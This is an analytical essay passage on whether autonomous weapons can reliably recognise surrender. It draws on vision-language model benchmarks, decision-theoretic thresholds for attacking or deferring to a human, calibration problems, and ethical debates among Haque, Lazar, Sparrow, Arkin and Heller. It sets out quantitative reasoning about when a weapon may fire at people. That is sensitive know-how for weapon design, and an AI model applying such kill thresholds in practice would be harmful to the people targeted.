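A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text. In principle, it can use the whole scene, including details such as a uniform, a blocked road or other people, to interpret a gesture.

Early results were poor. Bossen and colleagues tested three openly available models on eight short videos of one actor, who stood one to two metres from the camera in front of a white wall. The models had to choose among nine labels, such as "stop", "reverse" and "hail", and their F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. Descriptions written by licensed drivers scored only 0.70 by the same method, so either the gestures or the scoring was ambiguous. In an informal trial, the team also showed ChatGPT-4o a picture of a girl walking with her arms at her sides, and it described her as raising one arm and waving or pointing. *Looking and Listening Inside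 and Outside* (2026), apparently drawing on the same pilot study, suggests adding sound, since a whistle or siren can show that someone is directing traffic and help a car identify whom to watch.

*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tests separately whether a model can name a gesture and whether it can choose the right response. It pairs each of 600 photographs of six hand gestures with eight described settings, such as a building site with a moving crane, for a total of 4,800 questions. For each question, the model must name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop at once, take extra care, get help, do nothing special, or check with a person.

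GPT-4o, the best of the five models, named the gesture correctly 98.4 percent of the time but chose the right response only 53.3 percent of the time. A rule that ignored the photograph and always gave the most common response for the setting would have scored 58.3 percent. GPT-4o beat that rule on macro-F1, 52.6 to 37.3 percent, because it also used the rarer responses. Telling the models the gesture instead of showing them the photograph improved their scores by at most 3.2 percentage points, so their main difficulty was connecting the gesture to the setting.

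Some of the errors resemble a missed surrender. In 200 questions, a person alone in a hospital ward or care home made the "call" gesture, with thumb and little finger extended, and the right response was to get help. GPT-4o chose to get help 98 times and treated the other 102 cases as harmless. Across all the questions, it recognised the gesture but failed to intervene when it should have in 20.4 percent of cases, and intervened needlessly in 2.9 percent. Checking with a person was the right answer to a quarter of the questions, but the other four models almost never chose it, so they would not suit a system that relies on deferring uncertain cases to people.

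There are two reasons to treat the 53 percent with caution. First, the correct answers were a small group's consensus on 48 combinations of gesture and setting. Each combination covers 100 photographs, so one debatable answer affects 100 questions, and Kim and colleagues say their answers for the pedestrian crossing are open to dispute. Second, the GPT-4o version tested dates from August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Before such models were in wide use, the legal scholar Joshua Hughes argued that deep learning is inherently unable to comprehend context and can appear to work as intended when it doesn't. The *SafeGesture* results are consistent with that description, but a test of older models cannot show that the limitation is inherent.

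Newer models are much better at simple tasks, though still not dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8 percent (range 80.5 to 92.4 percent). Given four tries, these models could solve every family at least once, so they were able to do the tasks but not reliably.

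Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. This suggests that thinking longer is unlikely to make up for a poor view. However, the exam is general, so its error rates are not estimates for gestures. They should also be higher than those on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

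The consistent score matters more for a weapon. A robot facing a man with his hands up may have to judge him dozens of times before anyone detains him, and one wrong answer could kill him. Designers can require several answers in a row to agree before the machine acts. Li, Gao and Fu tried this with police gestures and found that it made the output steadier but slower and less accurate. In a weapon, the delay would often be acceptable before firing but not before holding fire.

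### The missing test for surrender

A limited search in December 2026 found no public dataset of people surrendering and no published test of whether a machine can recognise surrender. Armed forces or manufacturers may have secret tests.

The closest military datasets label the objects and people in an image but not what the people are doing. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) has 7,985 images labelled with four classes: tank, drone, soldier and people. *UAV-GESTURE* has 119 outdoor clips of gestures, but the people in them are directing the drone, using 13 signals for guiding aircraft and helicopters.

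Proposals are easier to find than measurements of accuracy. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) suggests that artificial intelligence could recognise basic signs of surrender, including electronic beacons, and calls such problems "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its worked example is a program that finds red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* proposes shifting the burden of identification from the protected person to the attacker. The weapon would also tell its operator, where possible, about anyone it recognises.

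Accuracy figures for traffic gestures cannot show how reliably machines recognise surrender. Two raised arms may be easier to spot than the difference between "stop" and "slow down", and a system trained on surrender might do better than 91 percent on clear daylight footage. But traffic officers use standard commands and want drivers to see them, while surrendering soldiers may improvise, lie wounded or hide the signal from their own side. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* claims that machines can already recognise surrender reliably. This may be true of some systems in some conditions, but the claim needs a measured miss rate to support it.

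## How the costs of error fix the confidence needed to act

A weapon that can misread people will sometimes have to attack or hold fire when its target may have surrendered. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to work out how likely surrender must be before the weapon must hold fire, by comparing the harm of attacking someone who has surrendered with the harm of failing to attack someone who has not.

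### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a person has surrendered. Let W be the cost of attacking someone who has surrendered, and H the cost of holding fire against someone who has not. An attack is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost (its average cost over many such cases) is p × W. Holding fire is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × H. Attacking is the less costly choice only if

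p × W < (1 − p) × H,

which rearranges to

p < H / (W + H).

If W is 99 times H, the weapon must hold fire unless the probability of surrender is below 1 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent. Only the ratio of W to H matters, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many times worse one mistake is than the other but doesn't have to assign a value to a life.

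*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle for machine learning that a classifier should give the answer with the lowest expected cost. The same formula had appeared in medicine by 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. If W is much larger than H, holding fire is like treating malaria, and the weapon should do it even when surrender is unlikely.

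W is how much worse it is to attack a surrendered soldier than to spare him, and H is how much worse it is to spare a fighter than to attack him. H varies from one encounter to the next. Sparing a lone rifleman in an empty field may do little harm, while sparing a machine-gunner who covers a road could lead to the deaths of everyone in the next convoy. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles such variation by giving each case its own threshold. A weapon with one fixed threshold would hold fire too often in some encounters and fire too readily in others.

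The formula also applies to feigned surrender, as long as p is the probability that the person has really given up, not just that his hands are raised. If nine in ten soldiers who raise their hands are bluffing, p is still 10 percent, ten times the limit in the example, so the weapon should hold fire. Frequent bluffing would probably raise H as well, since a man who fakes surrender may be about to shoot somebody. But H would have to exceed a ninth of W for attacking him to do less expected harm than holding fire.

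### A thousand encounters

Suppose a weapon meets 1,000 people, 50 of whom are surrendering. Its recognition system misses 10 percent of real surrenders and falsely detects a surrender in 5 percent of the other encounters. These rates are invented, though a recent system missed the police "stop" signal at a similar rate, about one time in eleven. The weapon attacks whenever the system detects no surrender, and W is again 99 times H. The table compares this case with one in which 200 of the 1,000 people are surrendering.

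| | 50 real surrenders | 200 real surrenders |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering people attacked | 5 | 20 |
| Fighters spared by mistake | 47.5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 94.75% | 94% |
| Accuracy of a system that never recognises surrender | 95% | 80% |
| Probability of surrender after "no signal seen" | 0.55% | 2.6% |
| Result against the 1% threshold | Passes | Fails |
| Total cost of errors, in multiples of H | 542.5 | 2,020 |
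| Total cost if the weapon never fires | 950 | 800 |

With 50 surrenders, the system detects no signal in an average of 907.5 encounters, and five of those people have surrendered, which gives the 0.55 percent. Its accuracy is slightly lower than that of a useless system that never recognises surrender and would attack all 50. With 200 surrenders, its accuracy is 14 points higher than the useless system's, but it fails the 1 percent test. An official who looked only at how much more accurate the weapon was than the useless system would have more confidence in it in the setting where it should not be used.

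Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, proposes a better comparison, which divides a system's expected cost by that of the best system that ignores its input and always makes the same decision. If the ratio is above 1, users would do better to discard the system. Here the best fixed decision is never to fire, and the ratio is 0.57 with 50 surrenders but 2.5 with 200, where the weapon's errors do more harm than never firing would.

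The system passes only below about 88 surrenders per 1,000 encounters. To pass with 200 surrenders, it would need a miss rate below about 3.8 percent, if its false recognition rate stayed the same. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot serve as a deployment threshold. Officials need the miss rate and the false recognition rate separately, an estimate of the base rate, and a ratio of costs.

Testers can measure the two error rates in trials even if they stage far more surrenders than a battle would contain. Ferrer's method then combines those rates with the base rate expected in use. This works only if the staged surrenders are about as hard to recognise as real ones.

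Other common scores also have built-in weights for each kind of error. Accuracy treats a missed surrender and a needless restraint as equally bad. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for surrendering people and for fighters, gives more weight to errors on the rarer group, as Ferrer shows. It treats a missed surrender as 19 times as bad as a needless restraint when there are 50 surrenders and 950 fighters, but only four times as bad when there are 200 surrenders and 800 fighters. Killing a man who has surrendered is no more acceptable when more of his comrades have also surrendered, so testers should choose the weights themselves rather than take them from a scoring formula.

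When the system reports a surrender in the first setting, it is right only 49 percent of the time. The weapon should still hold fire, because 49 percent is far above 1 percent.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

So far the weapon has had only two choices. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that a system's possible decisions need not match the possible truths, and can include abstaining. In Ferrer's example of a brain scan, the patient either has a tumour or does not, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests.

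The standard treatment of abstention is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets it out for a system whose errors each cost 1 and whose abstentions each cost c, where c is less than one half. The system should abstain whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less. With two possible answers, this means abstaining when p, the probability of one of them, lies between c and 1 − c. If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should answer only when p is below 20 percent or above 80 percent.

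For surrender, the two errors have different costs, so the range is lopsided. Let D be the cost of handing the case to a person. Deferral beats attacking if D < p × W, and beats holding fire if D < (1 − p) × H. It is therefore the best choice when

D / W < p < 1 − D / H.

If W is 99 times H and D is a tenth of H, the weapon should attack only if p is below about 0.1 percent, hold fire without asking if p is above 90 percent, and ask a person in between. The option to ask makes the standard for attacking ten times stricter, because attacking must now be better than asking as well as better than holding fire. As D rises, the range of p in which the weapon should ask shrinks from both ends, and it disappears once D reaches 0.99 of H.

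In the example with 50 surrenders, a deferral at a tenth of H would be better than acting on either of the system's answers. The chance of surrender is 0.55 percent after "no signal seen" and 49 percent after "signal seen", and both figures fall inside the range for deferral. The weapon should then refer all 1,000 encounters to a person, which makes the recognition system pointless. A system that gave graded probabilities could refer fewer, because it might put the chance of surrender well below 0.1 percent in some encounters.

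D includes the operator's time, the risk that an enemy shoots or escapes during the delay, and the risk that the operator misjudges the scene. If operators miss some surrenders themselves, the cost of asking them rises with p, and the simple formula overstates the benefit of deferring. D also depends on the organisation using the machine. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes 15 deployments of face recognition by the South Wales police, which identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and produced 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thinks careful human checks could make such a system workable at a public event. But he finds it hard to imagine how an officer in a gunfight could handle the same alarms from a body camera, and he argues against deploying such technology where the organisation cannot handle its errors.

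When the probability falls in the middle range, a system can also collect more evidence. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that doctors order tests when a disease is too likely to dismiss but not likely enough to treat. A drone might fly to the other side of a wall for the same reason. A weapon that holds fire can still attack later, whereas an attack can't be undone. If another look is possible, H should be the cost of waiting for it, which may be far lower than the cost of letting a fighter go.

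### When the stated probability is wrong

All these rules need calibrated probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that only rank cases are not enough. A system might correctly rate one man as more likely to have surrendered than another and still give both probabilities that are far too low.

Small errors matter when the threshold is low. If a system estimates a probability of 0.5 percent when the true figure is 3 percent, it is off by 2.5 percentage points, and the weapon attacks at an expected cost of 2.97 times H when holding fire would have had an expected cost of 0.97 times H. The average calibration gap of 4 points for *GestureFuse* on police gestures is four times the range of probabilities in which this weapon may attack. The gap could be smaller at very low probabilities, but the average doesn't show whether it is.

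A change of setting can make a system poorly calibrated even if the software stays the same. Suppose engineers calibrate the system in trials with 50 surrenders per 1,000 encounters, so that it outputs a 0.55 percent probability of surrender when it detects no signal. On a front where 200 in 1,000 are surrendering, the correct probability for the same observation is 2.6 percent. The system will still output 0.55 percent, and the weapon will attack. To correct this, the unit would need to know the new base rate, which may be hard to estimate while whole companies are deciding whether to surrender.

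Chow's rule has the same problem. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best balance between mistakes and abstentions. It reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. Engineers can also try many thresholds on test data instead of using the formula, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This corrects for systematic errors in the stated probabilities, but the chosen threshold depends on the base rate and conditions of that test.

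The rules can be applied without perfect calibration everywhere, however, because a system needs only to determine which side of each cut-off p falls on, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe. Whether a man's probability of surrender is 60 or 80 percent does not matter if the weapon will hold fire in either case. For a weapon with a 1 percent threshold, testers should therefore concentrate on cases the system rates as very unlikely to be surrenders, since all its attacks come from that group.

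### Looking again at the same scene

A camera records many frames a second, so a weapon could become nearly certain by looking repeatedly if the looks were independent. A system that misses 10 percent of surrenders on one look would then miss 1 percent both times if it looked twice. In the setting with 200 surrenders, the probability of surrender would fall from 2.6 percent after one look without a signal to 0.28 percent after two, and the weapon would pass its test.

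Two looks at the same man are rarely independent. If the system missed his raised hands because a wall hides them, it will miss them in the next frame too. Suppose half of the missed surrenders have a lasting cause like this. Then ten of the 200 people surrendering stay unrecognised however often the system looks. Even if it never mistook a fighter for someone surrendering, those ten would be 1.2 percent of the 810 people in whom it detected no signal. Further looks from the same position could not bring the probability that such a person is surrendering below 1 percent.

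Independent errors would not always help either. With a 10 percent miss rate, the system has an 88 percent chance of missing a man with his hands up at least once in 20 independent looks, and one miss is enough to kill him if the weapon may fire after any look. The miss rate for a whole encounter therefore depends on how the weapon combines the results of its looks, and it could be far higher or lower than the rate measured on single frames.

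To gain real evidence, the weapon needs a second look that would fail for different reasons from the first, such as a view from another angle or through another sensor. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* recommends evidence that is both independent and diverse, and gives the example of a red cross, whose colour may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. Looking longer through that sensor would not help. Dietterich similarly recommends combining diverse models to reduce the risk that they all share a critical error. Two models trained on the same footage of soldiers raising both arms might both fail to recognise a man who can raise only one.

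### How sure a person must be before killing

The formula permits any level of risk if H is large enough, and many moral philosophers object to this. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, the legal scholar Adil Haque (2012) asked how certain a soldier must be that someone is a combatant and not a civilian before attacking. His argument carries over fairly easily to surrender, because the law forbids attacks on surrendered soldiers as well as on civilians.

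Haque criticizes what he calls the Balancing Approach, in which the required certainty rises and falls with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Suppose that sparing a machine-gunner who is still fighting would lead to the deaths of nine soldiers, and that designers count every death equally. H is then nine times W, so the probability that he has surrendered must reach 90 percent before the weapon holds fire. The weapon could therefore kill a man who had very probably surrendered. Haque thinks such results refute the approach, and he attributes them to its neglect of the moral differences between killing and letting die and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally.

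Under Haque's alternative, a soldier may not intentionally kill someone he believes to be a civilian, or someone he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the stakes. Above that minimum, the certainty required depends on how much harm each possible error would do, with extra weight against killing. For a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, Haque almost always requires conclusive reason to believe that the target is a combatant. Soldiers must also accept whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, and must hold fire if they cannot or will not accept it.

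Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, keeps a minimum but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not to be a combatant. This version is easier to build into a machine, which can compute a probability but may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Applied to surrender, it would forbid attack whenever p was 50 percent or more. Ferzan also argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die if he adds it again above the minimum. The minimum matters only when designers set H higher than W, as in the case of the machine-gunner, so it changes nothing for a weapon with a 1 percent threshold.

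The philosopher Seth Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, rejects a fixed standard of certainty for killing, such as the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials, and prefers to put moral duties into decision theory. He is a deontologist, so he thinks some acts can be wrong even when they bring about the best outcome. In *Duty and Doubt*, he argues that this view is compatible with multiplying probabilities by costs, because the costs can reflect how wrong it is to kill as well as how many people die. In the machine-gunner case, he could make W much larger than the cost of one death the soldier merely fails to prevent. The threshold would then fall without a separate minimum.

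One of Lazar's objections to probability cut-offs is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a weapon may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1 percent, and there is a 2 percent chance that a man has surrendered. If the designers split that chance into four, with 0.5 percent each for waving a cloth, calling out, lying down and raising his hands, the weapon could ignore all four. The formula avoids this because it adds the four together. Haque's minimum is also less vulnerable to this objection than a general rule for ignoring small risks, since it concerns a single question about one person.

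Fixed limits also cause problems when a decision affects more than one person. If two soldiers each have a 0.6 percent chance of having surrendered, a 1 percent limit would allow a weapon to attack either one. But the limit seems to rule out attacking both, because the chance that at least one has surrendered is about 1.2 percent. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that rights belong to individuals, not groups, so the limit applies to each soldier separately. The cost formula avoids the problem because a second target adds to both sides of the calculation.

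Whether the minimum is worth keeping depends partly on who sets the costs. Lazar's approach gives the right answer if the costs are right, but a commander under pressure could convince himself that H is very high. Haque's minimum would then stop him. A designer could combine the two by using the formula and capping its result at 50 percent, although Lazar would consider the cap unnecessary.

In another paper, *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that the risk someone takes of killing an innocent person affects how wrong the killing is, even when the victim does turn out to be innocent. Lazar imagines a demolition worker who hears that a sniper is firing on a crowd from the building she is about to demolish. Through a telescope she sees what looks like a man with a rifle, and is 99 percent sure that he is the sniper. She blows up the building, and he turns out to have been holding a camera.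 In a second version she has no telescope and no report of where the shots come from, thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that he is the sniper, and kills him anyway. An innocent man dies in both versions, but Lazar thinks the second killing wrongs him more gravely, because it shows more disrespect for him and makes his safety depend more on luck.

If Lazar is right, W grows faster than in proportion to the probability of surrender, so a formula that uses the W of a low-risk attack sets the threshold too high. The correction is probably small at a threshold of 1 percent and large at 40 percent. His argument rests on what an action reveals about the attitude of the person who takes it, and although a machine has no such attitude, the people who choose its threshold do.

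Lazar adds a rule that lets people decline a morally better option if it would require too great a sacrifice from them. A soldier who fears for his life might appeal to this rule when he fires at a man who may have surrendered. A robot has no life to protect, so the excuse would cover only the risk to people nearby, and the duty Haque describes, to accept risk to gain certainty, would be stronger for an army that has only a machine to lose.

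### Whether the costs fit on one scale

Lazar argues that refusing to compare the killing of a man who has surrendered with the loss of a soldier leads to paralysis. A critic might object that these are different kinds of wrong, with no common unit. But suppose two wrongs, K and N, are incomparable. Then even a small chance of K must be incomparable with N. Otherwise one could start with a chance of K small enough to matter less than N, raise it until the two were roughly equal, and so compare K with N. Almost every choice in war carries some small chance of killing a protected person, so if that wrong were incomparable with others, almost no choice in war could be better or worse than another.

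Another way to avoid comparing the two wrongs is to rank one absolutely above the other, so that no military gain could justify killing someone who has surrendered. The essay *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* argues that such rankings break down under risk. A ban that applies at any risk above zero forbids almost everything, since nearly every act carries some risk of killing an innocent person, while a ban that applies only at certainty never applies. An army could accept the first result for autonomous weapons and conclude that machines should never attack people. That position is coherent, but its supporters would have to explain why the same reasoning does not forbid soldiers to shoot.

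Lazar's argument shows that people must be able to compare the two wrongs, but not that they can state an exact ratio. He accepts that comparisons may be rough. Someone might say that attacking a surrendered soldier is between 50 and 500 times as bad as sparing a fighter, which puts the threshold between about 2 percent and 0.2 percent. The example system, at 0.55 percent, passes if the ratio is 50 but fails if it is 500.

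### Who chooses the weights

Medicine has used the threshold model for about half a century without settling this problem. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the probability at which doctors should treat, and notes that this probability varies with how each clinician weighs risks and benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for the values of the person deciding, who may be the patient. This works because the patient bears the harm of both the disease and the treatment. With an autonomous weapon, W falls on an enemy soldier whom nobody will consult, while H falls mainly on the side that chooses the weights, which gives that side a reason to set W too low.

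Ferrer recommends setting costs with experts in the task. Officers can estimate how many casualties a spared machine-gunner is likely to cause, but weighing those casualties against the life of a man who has given up is outside their expertise. Engineers can avoid stating costs by limiting rates instead, but somebody still has to choose the limits. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, for example, limits how often a system may abstain.

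A decision to act implies weights for the possible errors, even if no one states them. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar infers these weights from the decision itself. If Allie demolishes a building for profit despite an 80 percent chance that an innocent person is inside, she treats avoiding that person's death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit. If the chance is 1 percent, she treats it as worth at most 100 times the profit.

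The same calculation applies to a weapon. In the first setting, the system leaves five surrendered people among 902.5 fighters, so anyone who lets the weapon attack on that evidence treats killing a surrendered soldier as at most about 180 times as bad as sparing a fighter. With 200 surrenders, the figure drops to 38. Officials could publish this number with the miss rate, so that people who disagree about the right weight could at least see which weight the officials had accepted. The calculation does not determine who has the authority to accept that weight on behalf of the people the weapon may kill.

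## Three standards of reliability and the arguments for each

Officials who cannot agree on a ratio of costs might set the deployment threshold by comparison instead, and allow the weapon once it recognises surrender as well as the soldiers it would replace. This looks simpler, but soldiers' actual record may be worse than what a surrendering enemy is entitled to expect from them. Sparrow sees at least two places to fix the standard, and arguably three:

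1. The *empirical standard of human warfighters*: a robot is reliable once it achieves or approaches what soldiers actually achieve in the field.
2. The *reasonable expectation standard*: a robot is reliable once it reaches or approaches the performance of soldiers who meet their moral obligations, which means making every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered before attacking.
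3. *Perfection*: a robot is reliable only once it approaches 100 percent accuracy in recognising which enemy forces have surrendered and which have not.

The three standards can allow very different error rates. Suppose one soldier in ten never checks and misses every surrender, while the other nine check carefully and still miss 6 percent. Overall, soldiers would miss 15.4 percent. A robot that missed 10 percent would meet the empirical standard but fail the reasonable expectation standard, and perfection would require a miss rate close to zero.

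Which standard is right depends partly on moral theory. Sparrow thinks consequentialists, who judge the rules of war by their results, should favour the empirical standard, because a robot that does better than soldiers will kill fewer people who have surrendered. Deontologists, including followers of Kant, should want at least the reasonable expectation standard. In Sparrow's view, this only means that an army owes surrendered enemies at least as much when it sends a robot as when it sends a person.

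The argument for perfection rests on a distinction between blame and obligation. A soldier who looks carefully, sees no signal and kills a man who has surrendered may deserve no blame, but he has still done something he was obliged never to do. His reasonable effort affects how he should be judged, but not the man's right not to be attacked. Sparrow adds that human senses and intelligence are limited, whereas a machine's ability to recognise objects or intentions has no obvious upper limit, so people need not limit what they demand of machines to human performance. He considers this argument more contentious than the case for the reasonable expectation standard, but still defensible.

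However, the available evidence limits how accurately any system can recognize surrender, so a demand for perfection amounts to a ban where walls hide people's hands or enemies often fake surrender. It could also keep out a robot that misses 2 percent of surrenders while the army continues to send soldiers who miss 15 percent. A defender of perfection could reply that the soldiers' failures are a reason to discipline soldiers, not to accept a machine's failures. That is a fair point, but it does not help people who surrender before the soldiers improve.

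Sparrow leaves the choice among the three standards to a larger debate about the ethical performance people should expect of robots. In 2015 he thought robots might not meet even the empirical standard for some time.

### The case for matching soldiers

Sparrow associates the empirical standard with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defended it for sparing noncombatants in general. Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, asks whether robots could obey the law of war as well as soldiers do without copying all of a human being's moral faculties. He is optimistic, and Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, list six reasons he gives:

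- A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire and gather information even if the enemy may destroy it.
- Its sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes.
- It feels no fear, hatred or exhaustion.
- It does not ignore new information just because it expected something else.
- It can combine information from more sources, and do it faster.
- In a mixed team, it can report violations that soldiers commit.

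The arguments about fear and expectation apply most directly to surrender. A soldier who expects an ambush may take raised hands for a trick, and a frightened soldier may shoot before finding out whether the surrender is real.

Arkin has called the present level of innocent civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". In a lecture, *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2016), he argued that if robots reduced these casualties, armies might have a moral duty to use them. He compared this argument with Human Rights Watch's position on precision-guided munitions in cities. He also warned that hasty deployment could lead to a dystopian future.

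In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he means to do. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall well short of this, especially in danger, so Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers can.

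In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a later reply to his critics, Heller (2025) calls his standard "strictly relational". Under this standard, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and the state that wants to use it must prove this. He thinks machines may well outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but he allows that in close fighting in dense cities this may take decades or never happen.

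In *‘Killer robots’ are coming. Is the US ready for the consequences?*, Wetzel (2022), a US Air Force officer who was then a fellow at the Atlantic Council, proposes a slightly higher baseline, under which such weapons "should pose less risk of error than a human operator". He also wants armed forces to calculate an expected error rate from demanding tests and to publish accuracy statistics.

The proposal does not specify which errors count. Suppose soldiers miss 10 percent of surrenders and needlessly spare 5 percent of fighters, while a robot misses 5 percent and needlessly spares 20 percent. In 1,000 encounters with 50 surrenders, the robot makes more than three times as many errors as the soldiers (192.5 against 52.5), yet it kills half as many people who have surrendered. It does less harm overall only if killing someone who has surrendered is more than 57 times as bad as needlessly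 sparing a fighter. Officials who compare the robot with people therefore still have to weigh the two errors against each other, unless the robot is better or worse on both.

Wetzel separately suggests that a strike is justified if a narrow, well-tested algorithm is at least 99 percent certain. This is a decision threshold, not a miss rate, and an algorithm could meet it when identifying a vehicle as a rocket launcher without checking whether the crew has surrendered.

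Heller presents matching human soldiers as a standard that even most critics who argue from consequences accept, but two of the texts he cites for this set a higher standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who are critics of autonomous weapons, compare the machine with "a competent and conscientious human soldier", and the sentence Heller quotes from Sparrow describes the reasonable expectation standard. If careless soldiers cause many of the misses, a robot could match the average soldier and still fail these critics' test.

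Arkin's point about self-preservation also supports a higher bar. He argues for building robots partly because they could do better than frightened soldiers, so requiring them only to match those soldiers would give up that advantage.

### Real soldiers and real machines

The empirical standard requires measured error rates for both soldiers and the machine in comparable encounters. Marta Bo, a legal scholar who disputes the claim that machines will be far more accurate than people, doubts that the comparison works. In passages that Heller quotes, she points out that there are no clear benchmarks for human decisions and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller replies that psychologists have studied decisions under stress closely enough to indicate how often soldiers will err in combat, and that armies have extensive figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. But the shooting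 figures only measure whether soldiers hit what they aim at, so they don't show how often soldiers aim at someone who has surrendered.

The evidence for machine accuracy has had little to do with war. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accuse Heller of comparing flawed humans with an ideal machine. They trace one of his figures, nearly 95 percent certainty in identifying weapons, to a company's promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Another, 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising consumer goods, comes from a company's own material. They also expect poor or unsuitable training data to make autonomous weapons brittle, so that small changes in conditions could cause large errors.

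Heller accepts that readers should treat corporate claims with caution, but argues that the problems with data and testing apply to soldiers too. No army can train a soldier for every situation he will face or safely expose him to a realistic fear of death. A machine can go through many more exercises, and it doesn't need to be afraid for them to be realistic. This is a good point about the machine, but much of the difficulty in recognizing surrender lies with the person in front of the camera. Actors in a trial are not wounded or terrified, and they probably know which gestures the testers want, so extra training runs with them may teach the machine little about how people actually surrender.

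Trabucco and Heller recognise that the comparison still has to be done. They propose a research programme that would break each legal rule into the tasks needed to obey it, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, estimate how far each can improve, and identify the situations in which each does better. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) cautions that reliability is not a simple quantity that testers can measure directly. A robot might be better than soldiers at spotting a white flag at 300 metres but worse at recognising a shouted offer to surrender from a cellar.

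Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, so under his test, a state that has measured neither its soldiers' miss rate nor its weapon's cannot yet send the weapon where people may try to surrender. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* expects many designs, and possibly all of them for a time, to fail proper tests of predictability and reliability. It warns that manufacturers and interested armed forces may then press officials to lower the requirements.

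### More encounters, more deaths

Even if a robot's miss rate is lower than the soldiers', it may kill more people who have surrendered, because an army may use it more. Suppose soldiers miss 10 percent of surrenders and encounter 1,000 of them in a campaign. If every miss is fatal, 100 people die. Robots that miss only 5 percent are twice as good, but an army that risks no lives by sending them may send them on many more raids. If they encounter 5,000 surrenders, 250 people die. In general, the total falls only if

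new encounters / old encounters < old miss rate / new miss rate.

When the miss rate halves, the number of surrenders encountered must less than double.

Harm can rise even if the number of encounters stays the same, because commanders may send robots into places they would not send soldiers. In the invented example below, robots do better than soldiers both in open country and in towns.

| | Open country | Town | Surrendered people killed |
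|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 900 surrenders, 5% missed | 100 surrenders, 30% missed | 75 |
| Robots | 300 surrenders, 3% missed | 700 surrenders, 20% missed | 149 |

The robots pass Heller's test in both settings, even though the number of deaths nearly doubles. Soldiers would have killed 225 people in the same battles, so robots were still the better choice. But most of the battles in the town might never have happened without the robots. Heller's test helps a commander decide whom to send into a given fight, and does not count the fights that happen only because robots are available.

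Heller discusses a related objection, that states will go to war more readily when machines bear the risk. He considers it the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks its supporters understate it, because weapons that killed fewer civilians would also make war easier to accept. He answers that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. If so, the objection is not unique to autonomous weapons, but someone who defends them by their consequences, as Heller does, still has to count the additional deaths.

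A better reply is to ask what the army would have done without the robots. Of the 4,000 additional surrenders in the first example, the robots recognise 3,800. If the army would have shelled those positions, many of these people would have died without a chance to surrender, and the expansion may have saved lives. If the army would have stayed where it was, the 200 people killed in the remaining cases are additional deaths, to be weighed against whatever the raids achieved. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so officials also need to know what the weapon will replace.

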